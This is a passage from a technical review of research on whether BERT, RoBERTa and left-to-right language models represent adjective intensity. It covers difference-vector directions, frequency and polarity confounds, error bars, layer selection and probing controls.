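If a direction represents intensity, it should help separate adjectives that have an intensity from those that don't. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested this on their 443 scalar and 443 relational adjectives. A relational adjective such as *wooden* expresses no degree, so its vector should be at right angles to the intensity direction, with a cosine near 0. Intense adjectives should have clearly positive cosines, and mild ones clearly negative. The researchers therefore took the absolute value of each cosine and trained a logistic regression classifier to find the best cut-off.

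| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole BERT vector | 0.946 |
| Whole fastText vector | 0.929 |
| Cosine with BERT's vector for *good* | 0.902 |
| Number of senses in WordNet | 0.714 |
| Word frequency | 0.669 |
| Absolute cosine with the intensity direction | 0.549 |

The intensity direction does little better than guessing, which would score 0.5. A classifier using the whole BERT vector made only 12 errors, some on adjectives that are hard to classify. Five of the eight relational adjectives it got wrong can also have a scalar meaning, as *sympathetic* can.

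With the cosine with *good* as its only input, the classifier reaches 0.902, and even word frequency does better than the intensity direction. The direction's low score is therefore more surprising than Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest when they point out that the classifier has only one number to work with. BERT's vectors clearly contain the distinction between scalar and relational adjectives, but the intensity direction captures almost none of it.

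This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, in which Garí Soler and Apidianaki call the direction "a pure and general representation of intensity". Part of the failure may come from the design of the test. An adjective in the middle of a half-scale, such as *beautiful*, could have a cosine near 0 even if the direction captured intensity perfectly, and the classifier would then label it relational. Subtracting *good* from *perfect* also shows only which way intensity increases, not where the zero point lies between words with some intensity and words with none.

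These explanations don't fully account for the low score. At least half of the adjectives in DEMELO and WILKINSON are the mildest or strongest on their half-scale. If the direction captured only intensity, relational adjectives would gather near 0 and many of these extreme words would stand out. The low score suggests that the direction also captures other properties, which relational adjectives have too. The direction is useful for ordering words that someone has already placed on the same half-scale, but it can't show whether a word belongs on a scale.

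### RoBERTa and the bare string

Lin and colleagues kept the difference-vector method, but instead of sentences they gave the model all the adjectives on a half-scale as one string, such as "good great wonderful awesome". They grouped the words because experiments had found that people distinguish a weak word from a strong one more sharply when both appear in the same context. They shuffled the words into ten orders and averaged each adjective's vectors so that its position in the string would not affect the ranking.

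They tested two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that also learns by predicting masked words. The table gives the best pairwise accuracy for each kind of input.

| Model | Input | DEMELO | CROWD | WILKINSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sentences | 0.646 | 0.735 | 0.902 |
| BERT-base | Bare string | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.967 |
| BERT-large | Sentences | 0.695 | 0.731 | 0.918 |
| BERT-large | Bare string | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.918 |
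| RoBERTa-base | Sentences | 0.557 | 0.645 | 0.820 |
| RoBERTa-base | Bare string | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.934 |
| RoBERTa-large | Sentences | 0.595 | 0.682 | 0.836 |
| RoBERTa-large | Bare string | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.934 |

With sentences, RoBERTa-base scores below fastText on both CROWD (0.645 against 0.685) and WILKINSON (0.820 against 0.836), but with bare strings it beats fastText on both datasets and beats every BERT result on CROWD. The model is the same in both cases, so its low scores with sentences were at least partly a product of the read-out. They do not by themselves show that it represents intensity worse than a static embedding does.

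BERT gains little from bare strings, so they are not a better input for every model. BERT's scores fall slightly or stay the same, except that BERT-base gets about four more pairs right on WILKINSON.

Such input is unnatural, and Google's phrase counts contain no instance of "good awesome wonderful great". Lin and colleagues admit they don't know why it works, but suggest that attention may pick out the competing adjectives and give little weight to most of the rest of a sentence. In one example, an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) in RoBERTa-base linked *good* to *great*, *wonderful* and *awesome*.

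If that is right, the two inputs measure slightly different things. In a bare string, the model can compare each adjective with the others, whereas in a sentence the adjective's vector has to encode its intensity without that comparison. Giving the model each adjective entirely alone would help to show whether RoBERTa does better because the competing adjectives are present or only because the sentence is absent.

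With bare strings, the two models hardly differ. BERT-large is ahead by 0.009 on DEMELO, and RoBERTa-large by 0.025 on CROWD. This also weakens the explanation Lin and colleagues propose for the difference between the models, that BERT learned finer distinctions of word meaning because its developers also trained it to judge whether one sentence follows another, which RoBERTa's developers did not.

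RoBERTa also did badly in an earlier test on adverbs. Lorge and Pierrehumbert (2023), in *Not wacky vs. definitely wacky*, ranked 24 adverbs on full scales, such as the one from *never* to *always*. Their best method took an adjective's vector with the adverb, subtracted its vector without the adverb, and compared the difference with a direction from the bottom of the scale to the top. BERT-large reached a pairwise accuracy of 0.64 and RoBERTa 0.53. For adverbs of frequency, RoBERTa's ranking correlated negatively with the correct one (Spearman's rho −0.32). Given the experiment on adjectives, it is risky to conclude from this that RoBERTa encodes less information about adverbs than BERT does.

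### Finding the right scale

An ordering makes sense only for adjectives that share a scale, so Lin and colleagues also tested whether an adjective's scale can be identified from its vector. For this they used sentences again. They added the vectors of the weakest and strongest adjectives on each half-scale to get a scale vector. Then, for each adjective in the dataset, they ranked all the scale vectors by cosine similarity to the adjective's vector.

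The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the correct scale, averaged over the adjectives. If the correct scale comes first for one adjective and fourth for another, the score is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625.

| Model | DEMELO | CROWD | WILKINSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.983 |
| BERT-base | 0.829 | 0.797 | 0.997 |
| BERT-large | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.997 |
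| RoBERTa-base | 0.668 | 0.705 | 0.906 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.777 | 0.757 | 0.977 |

The scores are high, but the task is easier than it sounds because the vector of the weakest or strongest adjective on a half-scale is part of the correct scale vector, which raises the cosine between them. On a half-scale of two words, this applies to both words.

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report a version without this advantage, which averages an adjective's cosine with all the other adjectives on a scale. BERT-large falls to 0.707 on DEMELO, 0.481 on CROWD and 0.938 on WILKINSON, and RoBERTa-base falls to 0.342, 0.203 and 0.612. FastText, with 0.748, 0.445 and 0.958, now beats every BERT and RoBERTa model on DEMELO and WILKINSON. The two versions also differ in which adjectives represent the scale, so leaving the adjective out may not explain the whole drop. Still, BERT's small lead over static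 embeddings depends on the scoring method.

### What the sentence contributes

Bare strings can work as well as sentences, and the 2020 results already suggested that BERT's use of context matters little to these rankings. Garí Soler and Apidianaki compared ten random web sentences with those their filter selected. With a direction from DEMELO, both sets gave 0.739 on CROWD and 0.918 on WILKINSON. With a direction from CROWD, the selected sentences did slightly better on DEMELO, at 0.646 against 0.626.

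The choice of sentences matters more when only one is used. With the direction from *awesome* minus *good*, accuracy on DEMELO fell from 0.659 with ten random sentences to 0.631 with one. With selected sentences, it fell only from 0.653 to 0.651. Averaging over ten sentences apparently removes most of the effect of an unsuitable one.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki offer two explanations. BERT's vectors may encode a word's general meaning and intensity regardless of the sentence, or most random sentences may use the adjective in its most common sense, which is often the sense on the half-scale. The experiment's design also reduces the effect of context. All the adjectives on a half-scale appear in the same ten sentences, so anything a sentence adds equally to all of them can't change their order. The method therefore measures something close to an average word meaning, much like a static embedding.

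BERT's averages still did better than word2vec vectors in most of the same study's tests. With a direction from a whole dataset, word2vec scored at most 0.633 on DEMELO, 0.657 on CROWD and 0.803 on WILKINSON, compared with 0.646, 0.739 and 0.934 for BERT. The fastText vectors that Lin and colleagues used came closer to BERT on CROWD and WILKINSON but still scored lower. With a direction from five pairs, word2vec scored 0.641 on DEMELO and 0.688 on CROWD, close to BERT's 0.650 and 0.700 with the selected web sentences. BERT's remaining advantage may come mostly from having learned better word meanings overall, and little from the particular sentence.

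Context can still change how BERT represents adjectives. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*, examined how an adjective's vector changes with its noun. The meaning of *skilled* depends on the noun, since surgeons and carpenters need different skills, while *French* means the same thing for both. *Tall* is in between, because the noun affects only how much height counts as tall. *Alleged* depends on the noun most of all, since an alleged plumber may not be a plumber.

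They built sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter", which differ only in the noun, and computed the cosine similarity between the adjective's two vectors. In all four models they tested, the vectors changed least for adjectives like *French*, more for those like *tall*, more still for those like *skilled*, and most for those like *alleged*. When they changed the person's name and kept the noun, the differences between the groups disappeared.

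A word's vector could also change in an unsystematic way, as it might for the two unrelated meanings of *bank*. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore trained two linear probes to predict an adjective's final vector. One received only the adjective's starting vector, and the other also received the noun's. They measured how much the noun raised the cosine between the predicted and actual vectors:

| Model | Adjectives like *French* | Adjectives like *skilled* |
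|---|---|---|
| Sentence-transformer | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| BERT-base | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| BERT-large | −0.002 | 0.008 |
| RoBERTa-large | −0.004 | −0.004 |

The effect is clear in the sentence-transformer, a model trained to give paraphrases similar vectors. It is small in BERT and absent in RoBERTa-large, where the adjective alone predicts the final vector with a cosine of about 0.99, so the noun can add almost nothing. With artificial vectors for invented nouns, the noun improved the prediction only in the sentence-transformer. So for BERT, there is good evidence that the noun changes the adjective's vector, but weak evidence that it does so by a general rule.

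Many of the adjectives in the ranking experiments are of the kinds that change with the noun. Goodale and Mascarenhas group *good*, *great*, *terrible* and *horrible* with *skilled*, and *large* and *happy* with *tall*. Their finding is compatible with the stable rankings, because the noun may change *good* and *great* in much the same way. When they describe a surgeon, both words are about skill at surgery, and *great* is still stronger than *good*.

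The averaged rankings can't show whether BERT adjusts the order when the context requires it. To test this, researchers would have to rank a word such as *hot* separately in sentences about drinks and sentences about people, since it belongs on a different scale for each.

### Left-to-right models

These experiments examine the layers only of models that process the words on both sides of an adjective, but most widely used models in 2026 process text from left to right. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect left-to-right models to represent adjectives very differently, even if they use them equally well. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the difference-vector method to scalar adjectives in the layers of a left-to-right model, so it remains unknown whether the BERT results hold for such models.

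The closest work, *Linking language model predictions to human behaviour on scalar implicatures* (Zinova, Arps and colleagues, 2025), examines a model's output. It used OPT-125m, a left-to-right model with 12 layers, the same number as the smaller BERT. The model received texts such as "This student is intelligent. Put differently, this student is not", and the study tracked the scores it assigned to *intelligent* and *brilliant* as possible next words. In 30 percent of 1,276 prompts, the model's top prediction repeated the weak adjective and so contradicted the first sentence. In a follow-up with sentences from a corpus, the score of the weak adjective nearly always fell after *not*, but the strong adjective overtook it in only about a third of cases. These scores show which word the model predicts next, which may not be the word its layers represent as more intense.

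Several studies from 2026 address related questions. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) trains classifiers on every layer to identify relations between concepts, but not differences in intensity. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* changes the internal vectors of LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo to influence whether they draw scalar implicatures. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tests only behaviour, measuring how Claude Haiku converts words ranging from *slightly* to *drastically* into numbers.

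*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) is closer in method, because it reads and changes the vectors that distinguish literal from metaphorical adjectives. Its prompts also avoid the main difficulty with left-to-right models by putting the noun before the adjective. In "The welcome was warm", for example, the vector for *warm* can reflect *welcome*.

The same word order would work for ranking adjectives by intensity. Bare strings would work less well, because the vector for an adjective can reflect only the adjectives before it. The vector for the first adjective in each string would reflect none of its competitors, and over many shuffles each adjective would follow any given competitor only half the time.

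## Could something other than intensity explain the rankings?

The difference-vector method could order adjectives correctly without measuring intensity, because its direction picks up any property that usually separates strong adjectives from mild ones, such as being rarer or having fewer senses. Chance and choosing the best layer can also raise a score.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020) included several baselines that help test these explanations. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of each, with the approximate number of correct pairs in brackets. The word2vec and BERT rows show the better of the two directions, and BERT's scores come from the web sentences.

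| Ranking by | DEMELO (548 pairs) | CROWD (330 pairs) | WILKINSON (61 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.575 (315) | 0.606 (200) | 0.754 (46) |
| Number of senses | 0.493 (270) | 0.658 (217) | 0.721 (44) |
| word2vec direction | 0.633 (347) | 0.657 (217) | 0.803 (49) |
| BERT direction | 0.646 (354) | 0.739 (244) | 0.918 (56) |

### Frequency and number of senses

Mild adjectives apply to more things than strong ones, so people have more occasions to use them. In Google's phrase counts, the mildest adjective is more frequent than the strongest in 75 percent of half-scales. In 67 percent it also has more senses in WordNet. The two patterns overlap because frequent words tend to have more senses.

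A ranking that treats rarer words as stronger gets many pairs right without any information about meaning. On CROWD, counting each word's senses does as well as word2vec, and better than the 2018 system that combined phrase patterns, a sentiment lexicon and paraphrases. Frequency fails when the stronger word is more common. For example, DEMELO ranks *silent* above *inaudible*, but *silent* is far more frequent.

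Such pairs show that BERT's direction can't measure rarity alone. On WILKINSON, frequency gets 15 pairs wrong and BERT gets only five wrong, so BERT must order at least ten of those 15 correctly. By the same reasoning, BERT must correctly order at least 44 of the pairs that frequency gets wrong on CROWD, and at least 39 on DEMELO.

Word frequency could still account for part of the scores. It has also caused problems in the gender bias research that inspired the method. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) reports that changes in word frequency can impair methods for removing gender bias from static embeddings.

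BERT's vectors also depend on word frequency. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of words in sentences that people had rated for similarity. Frequent words had lower cosines than rare ones, even after the team controlled for the human ratings and the number of senses. This is probably because a frequent word's vectors are more spread out. The team collected vectors for 39,621 words, from ten sentences each, and found the smallest sphere that contained each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.62.

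This bias would help the simpler of the two BERT rankings, which uses similarity to the strongest adjective. A mild adjective is usually frequent, which alone would tend to lower its cosine with the strongest one, so the method would correctly rank it as mild. On DEMELO, this ranking scores 0.591 and ranking by frequency scores 0.571 on the same pairs, so frequency might explain most of the result. On WILKINSON, the scores are 0.913 and 0.739. The bias is probably too weak to account for that gap, since frequency alone explained only 6 percent of the variation in cosine between different words.

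The direction used in the difference-vector method could encode rarity as well as intensity. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) studied the same BERT model that the adjective experiments used. Two of its 768 dimensions (the individual numbers in a vector) have unusually large parameters. In both, the size of a token's value correlates with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data. The correlation is strongest in the first layers for one dimension and around layers 4 to 6 for the other. It is weak in the final layers for both.

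Most of the best adjective rankings come from layer 8 or above, where these two dimensions carry less information about frequency. The exception is the WILKINSON score in the table, which comes from layer 6, but the method did slightly better on WILKINSON at layer 9 with caption sentences. The two dimensions are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the rankings, though other dimensions may also carry information about frequency.

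Left-to-right models have a different version of the problem. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight such models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen and OLMo 2. In five of them, between 12 and 38 dimensions had extreme values for most inputs and pushed the model toward predicting common tokens such as *the*. Setting these dimensions to zero made the models predict a wider range of tokens. In contrast, Puccetti and colleagues had found that BERT predicted frequent tokens more often without its outlier dimensions.

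In the left-to-right models, the dimensions reflect the frequency of the next token. An intensity direction from the last layer of such a model could therefore partly represent which words tend to follow strong adjectives, even if the adjectives themselves were equally common.

### Static embeddings

BERT's lead over word2vec is about 7 pairs out of 548 on DEMELO, 27 out of 330 on CROWD and 7 out of 61 on WILKINSON. The lead depends on which dataset the direction comes from. With a direction from WILKINSON, word2vec beats BERT on DEMELO, 0.593 to 0.584.

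In the study by Lin and colleagues, BERT with sentences leads fastText by only about 17 pairs on CROWD and 4 on WILKINSON.

The direction may still measure intensity, since a static embedding can contain intensity too. But these scores limit how much BERT's layers can have added, because a single fixed vector per word is enough to get most of the rankings right.

### Sampling uncertainty

The half-scales in each dataset are a small sample of those in English, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items as

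SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, which gives BERT an interval of 0.61 to 0.69 on DEMELO and 0.69 to 0.79 on CROWD. This calculation assumes enough items for the average to follow a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred. WILKINSON has only 61 pairs, so a Wilson interval is more suitable. It runs from 0.82 to 0.96 for BERT and from 0.69 to 0.88 for word2vec.

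Although these two intervals overlap, the difference between the methods could still be real, because both rank the same pairs. Miller recommends comparing two systems item by item. The published scores don't show which pairs each method got right, and on WILKINSON the conclusion depends on it:

- If BERT got every pair right that word2vec did, the two methods disagree on seven pairs, all in BERT's favour. Chance alone would produce so lopsided a result 1.6 percent of the time.
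- If word2vec got all five of BERT's errors right, they disagree on 17 pairs, and BERT wins 12 to 5. Chance would produce a result at least that lopsided 14 percent of the time.

A rough calculation is enough for the larger datasets. If every disagreement between the methods were a coin flip, the standard deviation of the lead would be the square root of the number of disagreements. On DEMELO, a lead of 7 is within one standard deviation if the methods disagree on at least 49 of the 548 pairs, which is likely. On CROWD, both methods get nearly all the tied pairs wrong, so they can disagree on at most about 113 pairs. A lead of 27 is therefore at least about 2.5 standard deviations, which would be too large to attribute to chance if the pairs were independent.

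But pairs from the same half-scale are not independent. If a method ranks *silent* below *soft*, *quiet* and *inaudible*, one misplaced word produces three errors. Some answers also follow from others. A method that puts *soft* below *quiet* and *quiet* below *inaudible* must put *soft* below *inaudible*.

For a random ranking of k words, the variance of the number of correct pairs is (2k + 5)/9 times what it would be if the pairs were independent. This factor is 1 for two words, 1.44 for four and 2.33 for eight, which is the largest number of words on any half-scale. For eight words, the standard error is therefore about 1.5 times the standard error that assumes independence. If it were that much larger for all of CROWD, BERT's lead there would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 standard deviations.

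The general remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations between items in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is 1 if a method gets pair i right and 0 if it doesn't, s̄ is the average, and the sum covers all combinations of two different pairs from the same half-scale, counted in both orders. Miller applied the correction to three common tests of language models. It made the standard error 1.1 times larger on one and three times larger on another, which has many questions about each text.

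Error bars remain uncommon. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them, notes that researchers have largely treated scores as exact measurements. Lin and colleagues do give standard deviations for their test of finding the right scale, typically about 0.01. These come from repeating the test with different sentences, so they leave out the larger uncertainty from the choice of adjectives.

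### Choosing the best layer

Reporting only the best of 12 layers also gives BERT an advantage over the baselines, because even useless layers would produce a good score now and then. Suppose that all 12 ordered the 61 pairs in WILKINSON by flipping coins. A single layer would average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.064, and the best of 12 independent draws is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean:

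0.50 + 1.63 × 0.064 ≈ 0.60

So even a model with no information about intensity would have an accuracy of about 0.60 on average if only its best layer were reported. BERT's accuracy of 0.918 is far above that, so layer selection alone can't explain it.

However, it could explain much of BERT's lead over static embeddings. If all 12 layers had the same true accuracy, close to what BERT scored, the same calculation would give a gain of about 18 pairs on DEMELO, 14 on CROWD and 4 on WILKINSON. BERT leads word2vec by 7, 27 and 7 pairs respectively.

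The calculation wrongly assumes that the layers are independent of each other and that the pairs are too. Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so neighbouring layers give similar rankings. There are effectively fewer than 12 attempts, which makes the real advantage smaller than calculated. But pairs from the same half-scale tend to be right or wrong together, which makes each layer's score more variable and the advantage larger. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without the rankings from every layer.

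Besides the 12 layers, Garí Soler and Apidianaki tried two directions and three sets of sentences for each test dataset. That makes 72 rankings per dataset for BERT, compared with two for word2vec.

A fairer test would choose the layer on one dataset and report its score on another, much as the researchers did in 2021 for telling scalar from relational adjectives. Lin and colleagues also report results for prompt templates that they chose on other datasets, but they report only the best layer.

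### Positive and negative adjectives

A direction made from *awesome* and *good* might represent praise instead of intensity. It would then rank positive half-scales correctly and negative ones backwards, because *bad* is closer to praise than *horrible* is.

The direction from *awesome* and *good* is unlikely to measure only praise. Garí Soler and Apidianaki looked up the adjectives in two sentiment lexicons, which covered 68 percent of those in DEMELO and 79 percent of those in CROWD. Of the adjectives they found, 51 percent were positive in DEMELO and 61 percent in CROWD. A direction that measured only praise should therefore get about half the pairs right on DEMELO and at most about 60 percent on CROWD, and any ties would lower those scores further. The direction from *awesome* and *good* scored 0.653 on DEMELO and 0.709 on CROWD.

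The polarity of the words used to build the direction affects how well it ranks adjectives. With BERT's vectors, *awesome* minus *good* gets about 23 more pairs right on DEMELO than *horrible* minus *bad*, and about 20 more on CROWD. CROWD has slightly more positive words than negative ones, which might explain some of its difference, but DEMELO is nearly balanced.

Better vectors for common words are one possible explanation, and differences in word frequency are another. In Google's phrase counts, *good* is about 28 times as frequent as *awesome*, while *bad* is only about 16 times as frequent as *horrible*. The positive direction may therefore reflect rarity more strongly, which helps on most half-scales. Neither explanation fits word2vec, where the negative pair does better on both datasets (0.613 against 0.602, and 0.661 against 0.624). Scoring positive and negative half-scales separately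 would show whether each direction works mainly on words of its own polarity.

### Crowded vectors and dominant dimensions

All the BERT rankings depend on cosines, which can be high in transformer models even for unrelated words. If word vectors pointed in all directions equally, the average cosine between two random words would be 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found it well above 0 in nearly every layer of BERT and two other models, which means the vectors are crowded into a narrow cone. The crowding generally increases in higher layers, though in BERT it is much stronger in layer 11 than in layer 12. In the last layer of GPT-2, a left-to-right model, any two words have a cosine of almost 1.

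Crowding makes cosines more alike but doesn't necessarily change their order. In the earlier invented example, the cosines with *gorgeous* were 0.86 for *pretty* and 0.95 for *beautiful*. If every word's vector had 20 as a third number, the cosines would be 0.990 and 0.995. *Beautiful* would still rank higher, but by much less. A fixed threshold for ties, such as 0.01, therefore means something different in each layer. To compare similarities across layers, Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between random words in the same layer.

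The intensity direction avoids part of this problem. The 20 is the same for every word, so subtracting *pretty* from *gorgeous* removes it. But the vectors that the method compares with the direction still contain it, which makes the cosines smaller.

A few dimensions produce most of the crowding. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine into a sum with one term per dimension. In layer 11 of BERT, the average cosine between random words was 0.506, and a single dimension supplied 88 percent of it. That dimension also largely determined which words seemed similar. When the researchers removed it, the new cosines explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the old ones. The figure was 21 percent when they removed the top dimension in layer 12, and removing the top dimension in the input layer made almost no difference.

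The dominant dimensions are a concern for the adjective rankings because similarity to the strongest adjective worked best at layer 11 on both DEMELO and CROWD. But the experimental design gives some protection. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. The adjectives on a half-scale appear in the same place in the same sentences, so the dimensions may take similar values for all of them.

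A simple remedy is to standardise the vectors. For each dimension, the researcher computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a large body of text, then replaces each value x with

z = (x − μ) / σ

Standardising gives every dimension the same average and spread, so none can dominate the cosine just because its values are large. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. It brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in nearly all layers of the four models, except the early layers of BERT. The later layers, which had seemed to represent word meaning poorly, now did about as well as the middle ones or better.

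A peak at one layer can therefore come from the scale of a few dimensions. Garí Soler and Apidianaki used the raw vectors and got similar rankings from the dot product, but large values dominate a dot product as well, so that check doesn't rule out the problem. Repeating the rankings with standardised vectors would be easy and would show whether the best layer stays the same.

### Conditional probing

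Comparing BERT's accuracy with a baseline's doesn't show how much BERT adds to the baseline. Suppose frequency correctly orders the 75 percent of pairs in which the stronger word is rarer, and a representation contains information only about the other 25 percent. A probe that orders those 25 percent correctly and guesses on the rest would score 62.5 percent, below frequency's 75 percent. The representation would seem to add nothing to frequency, although it contains the information that frequency lacks.

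Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this problem by training two probes. One receives the baseline B together with the representation R, and the other receives the baseline together with zeros. The difference in their performance is what the representation adds:

gain = performance(B, R) − performance(B, 0)

The team measures performance in bits of usable information, meaning information that a chosen type of probe can extract. The choice of probe matters because, in principle, the text already contains everything that can be computed from it. A model makes some of this information easier to extract.

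In a case study, the team used each word's input-layer vector as the baseline and predicted grammatical properties from later layers. The usual comparison suggested that RoBERTa loses information about parts of speech in its later layers. Conditional probing showed that the loss affects only information already available in the input layer, and that information the model adds from context persists into much deeper layers. For named entities and sentiment, conditional probing did not change the pattern across layers.

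To separate intensity from frequency, two probes could each predict which of two adjectives is stronger. The first, a baseline, would receive only the difference between the adjectives' log frequencies. The second would also receive the difference between their cosines with the intensity direction. If the second probe did better on half-scales that neither had seen in training, the direction would contain information about order that frequency doesn't provide. Adding sense counts and the corresponding word2vec cosines to the baseline would test those explanations at the same time.

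Using the cosine instead of BERT's full vector keeps the probe small. With 768 inputs and only a few hundred pairs, a probe could fit the training pairs by chance. The method also favors the baseline, because anything that frequency and intensity predict equally well counts toward the baseline, so a small gain would not prove that BERT's direction represents mostly frequency.

### The encoding probe

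In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual procedure. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the model's vector for a word from known features of that word. The score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the vectors that the prediction misses. They then remove one set of features, refit the regression and see how much the unexplained variance rises. Because the other features stay in the regression, the increase measures only what the removed set contributes beyond them.

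They applied the probe to BERT with two sets of features. The lexical set was each word's fastText vector, and the syntactic set included the word's part of speech, grammatical role and position in the sentence. Removing either set increased the unexplained variance in every layer, so syntax explained some variance that word identity did not. Removing the lexical set had the larger effect. RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, gave similar results.

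The larger lexical effect is hard to interpret because a larger set of numbers can explain more variance whatever it contains. In a speech model, reducing the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25 cut their contribution to about 57 percent of the original. The method also detects only linear relationships, its results depend on which features the researchers include, and it can't establish causation.

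An encoding probe for intensity could avoid the problem of size, since frequency and intensity are each a single number. For every adjective *a* on a half-scale, the regression would be

v(a) − v̄ = f(a) × α + i(a) × β + error

Here v̄ is the average vector of the half-scale's adjectives, each placed in the same sentence. Subtracting it removes most of what the adjectives share. The numbers f(a) and i(a) are the adjective's log frequency and its position in the human ranking, both relative to the half-scale's average. The regression estimates the vectors α and β from some half-scales and uses them to predict the adjectives' vectors on others. If the predictions get worse without i(a), intensity contributes something beyond frequency.

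The vector β could also be used as an intensity direction adjusted for frequency. The regression can separate intensity from frequency because, in a quarter of half-scales, the mildest word is not the more frequent one. If β ranked new adjectives as well as the original direction does, frequency would be unlikely to explain the rankings. Other properties, such as formality, could still contribute unless the regression included them.

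The increase in unexplained variance might be tiny even if intensity is easy to read from the vectors. Shen and colleagues found such a case in a speech model trained to identify speakers. A conventional probe could recover speech sounds from the model's top layers well above the baseline, yet those sounds explained almost none of the variation in the vectors.

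## When does a high probe score reflect the probe and not the model?

A trained probe can score well on vectors that contain no information about meaning. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) trained a neural classifier to label the relation between two words as synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy (one word is the broader term, as *animal* is for *dog*), meronymy (one names a part of the other) or no relation. The 10,000 word pairs were balanced across the five labels, so guessing would score about 0.2. When the team gave each word a random vector of 768 numbers instead of one from BERT, the classifier still reached an F1 score of 0.473 in English and 0.512 in German.

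A random vector contains no information about a word's meaning, but each word keeps the same vector, so the classifier can recognise the word. If *animal* is the broader term in most of its training pairs, the classifier can learn to answer "hypernymy" whenever it receives the vector for *animal*. This only works for words that occur in both the training and the test pairs. The baseline for BERT's vectors on this task is therefore 0.473 rather than 0.2.

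A classifier trained to recognise intense adjectives could do the same. A linear classifier with 768 inputs and an adjustable threshold can generally fit any division of 769 words into two groups. A perfect score on the training adjectives would therefore not show that the model represents intensity, and a perfect score on the same adjectives in new sentences would be little better evidence. The 2021 classifier that distinguished scalar from relational adjectives avoids this problem because the researchers tested it on adjectives it had not seen, and with random vectors it would have got about half of those right.

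### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that computes vectors in context with a recurrent network instead of a transformer. The real task was to label each word in newspaper text with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task used the same text and the same tags, but with random answers:

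1. For each word type (each distinct word in the text), draw one tag at random. Common tags are more likely, in proportion to their share of the real data.
2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence.

If *dog* draws the tag for adverbs, every *dog* in the training and test text counts as an adverb. No rule of English predicts this, so the probe has to learn the answer for each word separately. Selectivity, the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones, differed widely between probes:

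| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each tag. Adding a hidden layer lets the probe combine the numbers in more complicated ways, but here it improved accuracy by only 0.1 points. The larger probe also learned 92.8 percent of the random tags, so memorisation could account for the gain. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but selectivity with dropout was only 4.1.

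Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real task, though not that it did, so the probe's accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

The random tags also complicate comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do better only because word identity is easier to read from it. The probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy even on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. The 0.6-point difference between layers is therefore poor evidence that the first represents parts of speech better.

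Control tasks add little when the test words are new. A random tag for one word doesn't help predict the tag for another, so control accuracy on unseen words can't be better than chance. For the classifier that separates scalar from relational adjectives, selectivity would be its accuracy of 0.946 minus about 0.5.

Researchers still use selectivity. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it instead of raw accuracy to track how two left-to-right Pythia models acquire 12 properties during training. For properties of word sequences, such as how likely one token is to follow another, they assign the random label to the whole sequence because a probe could memorise that sequence.

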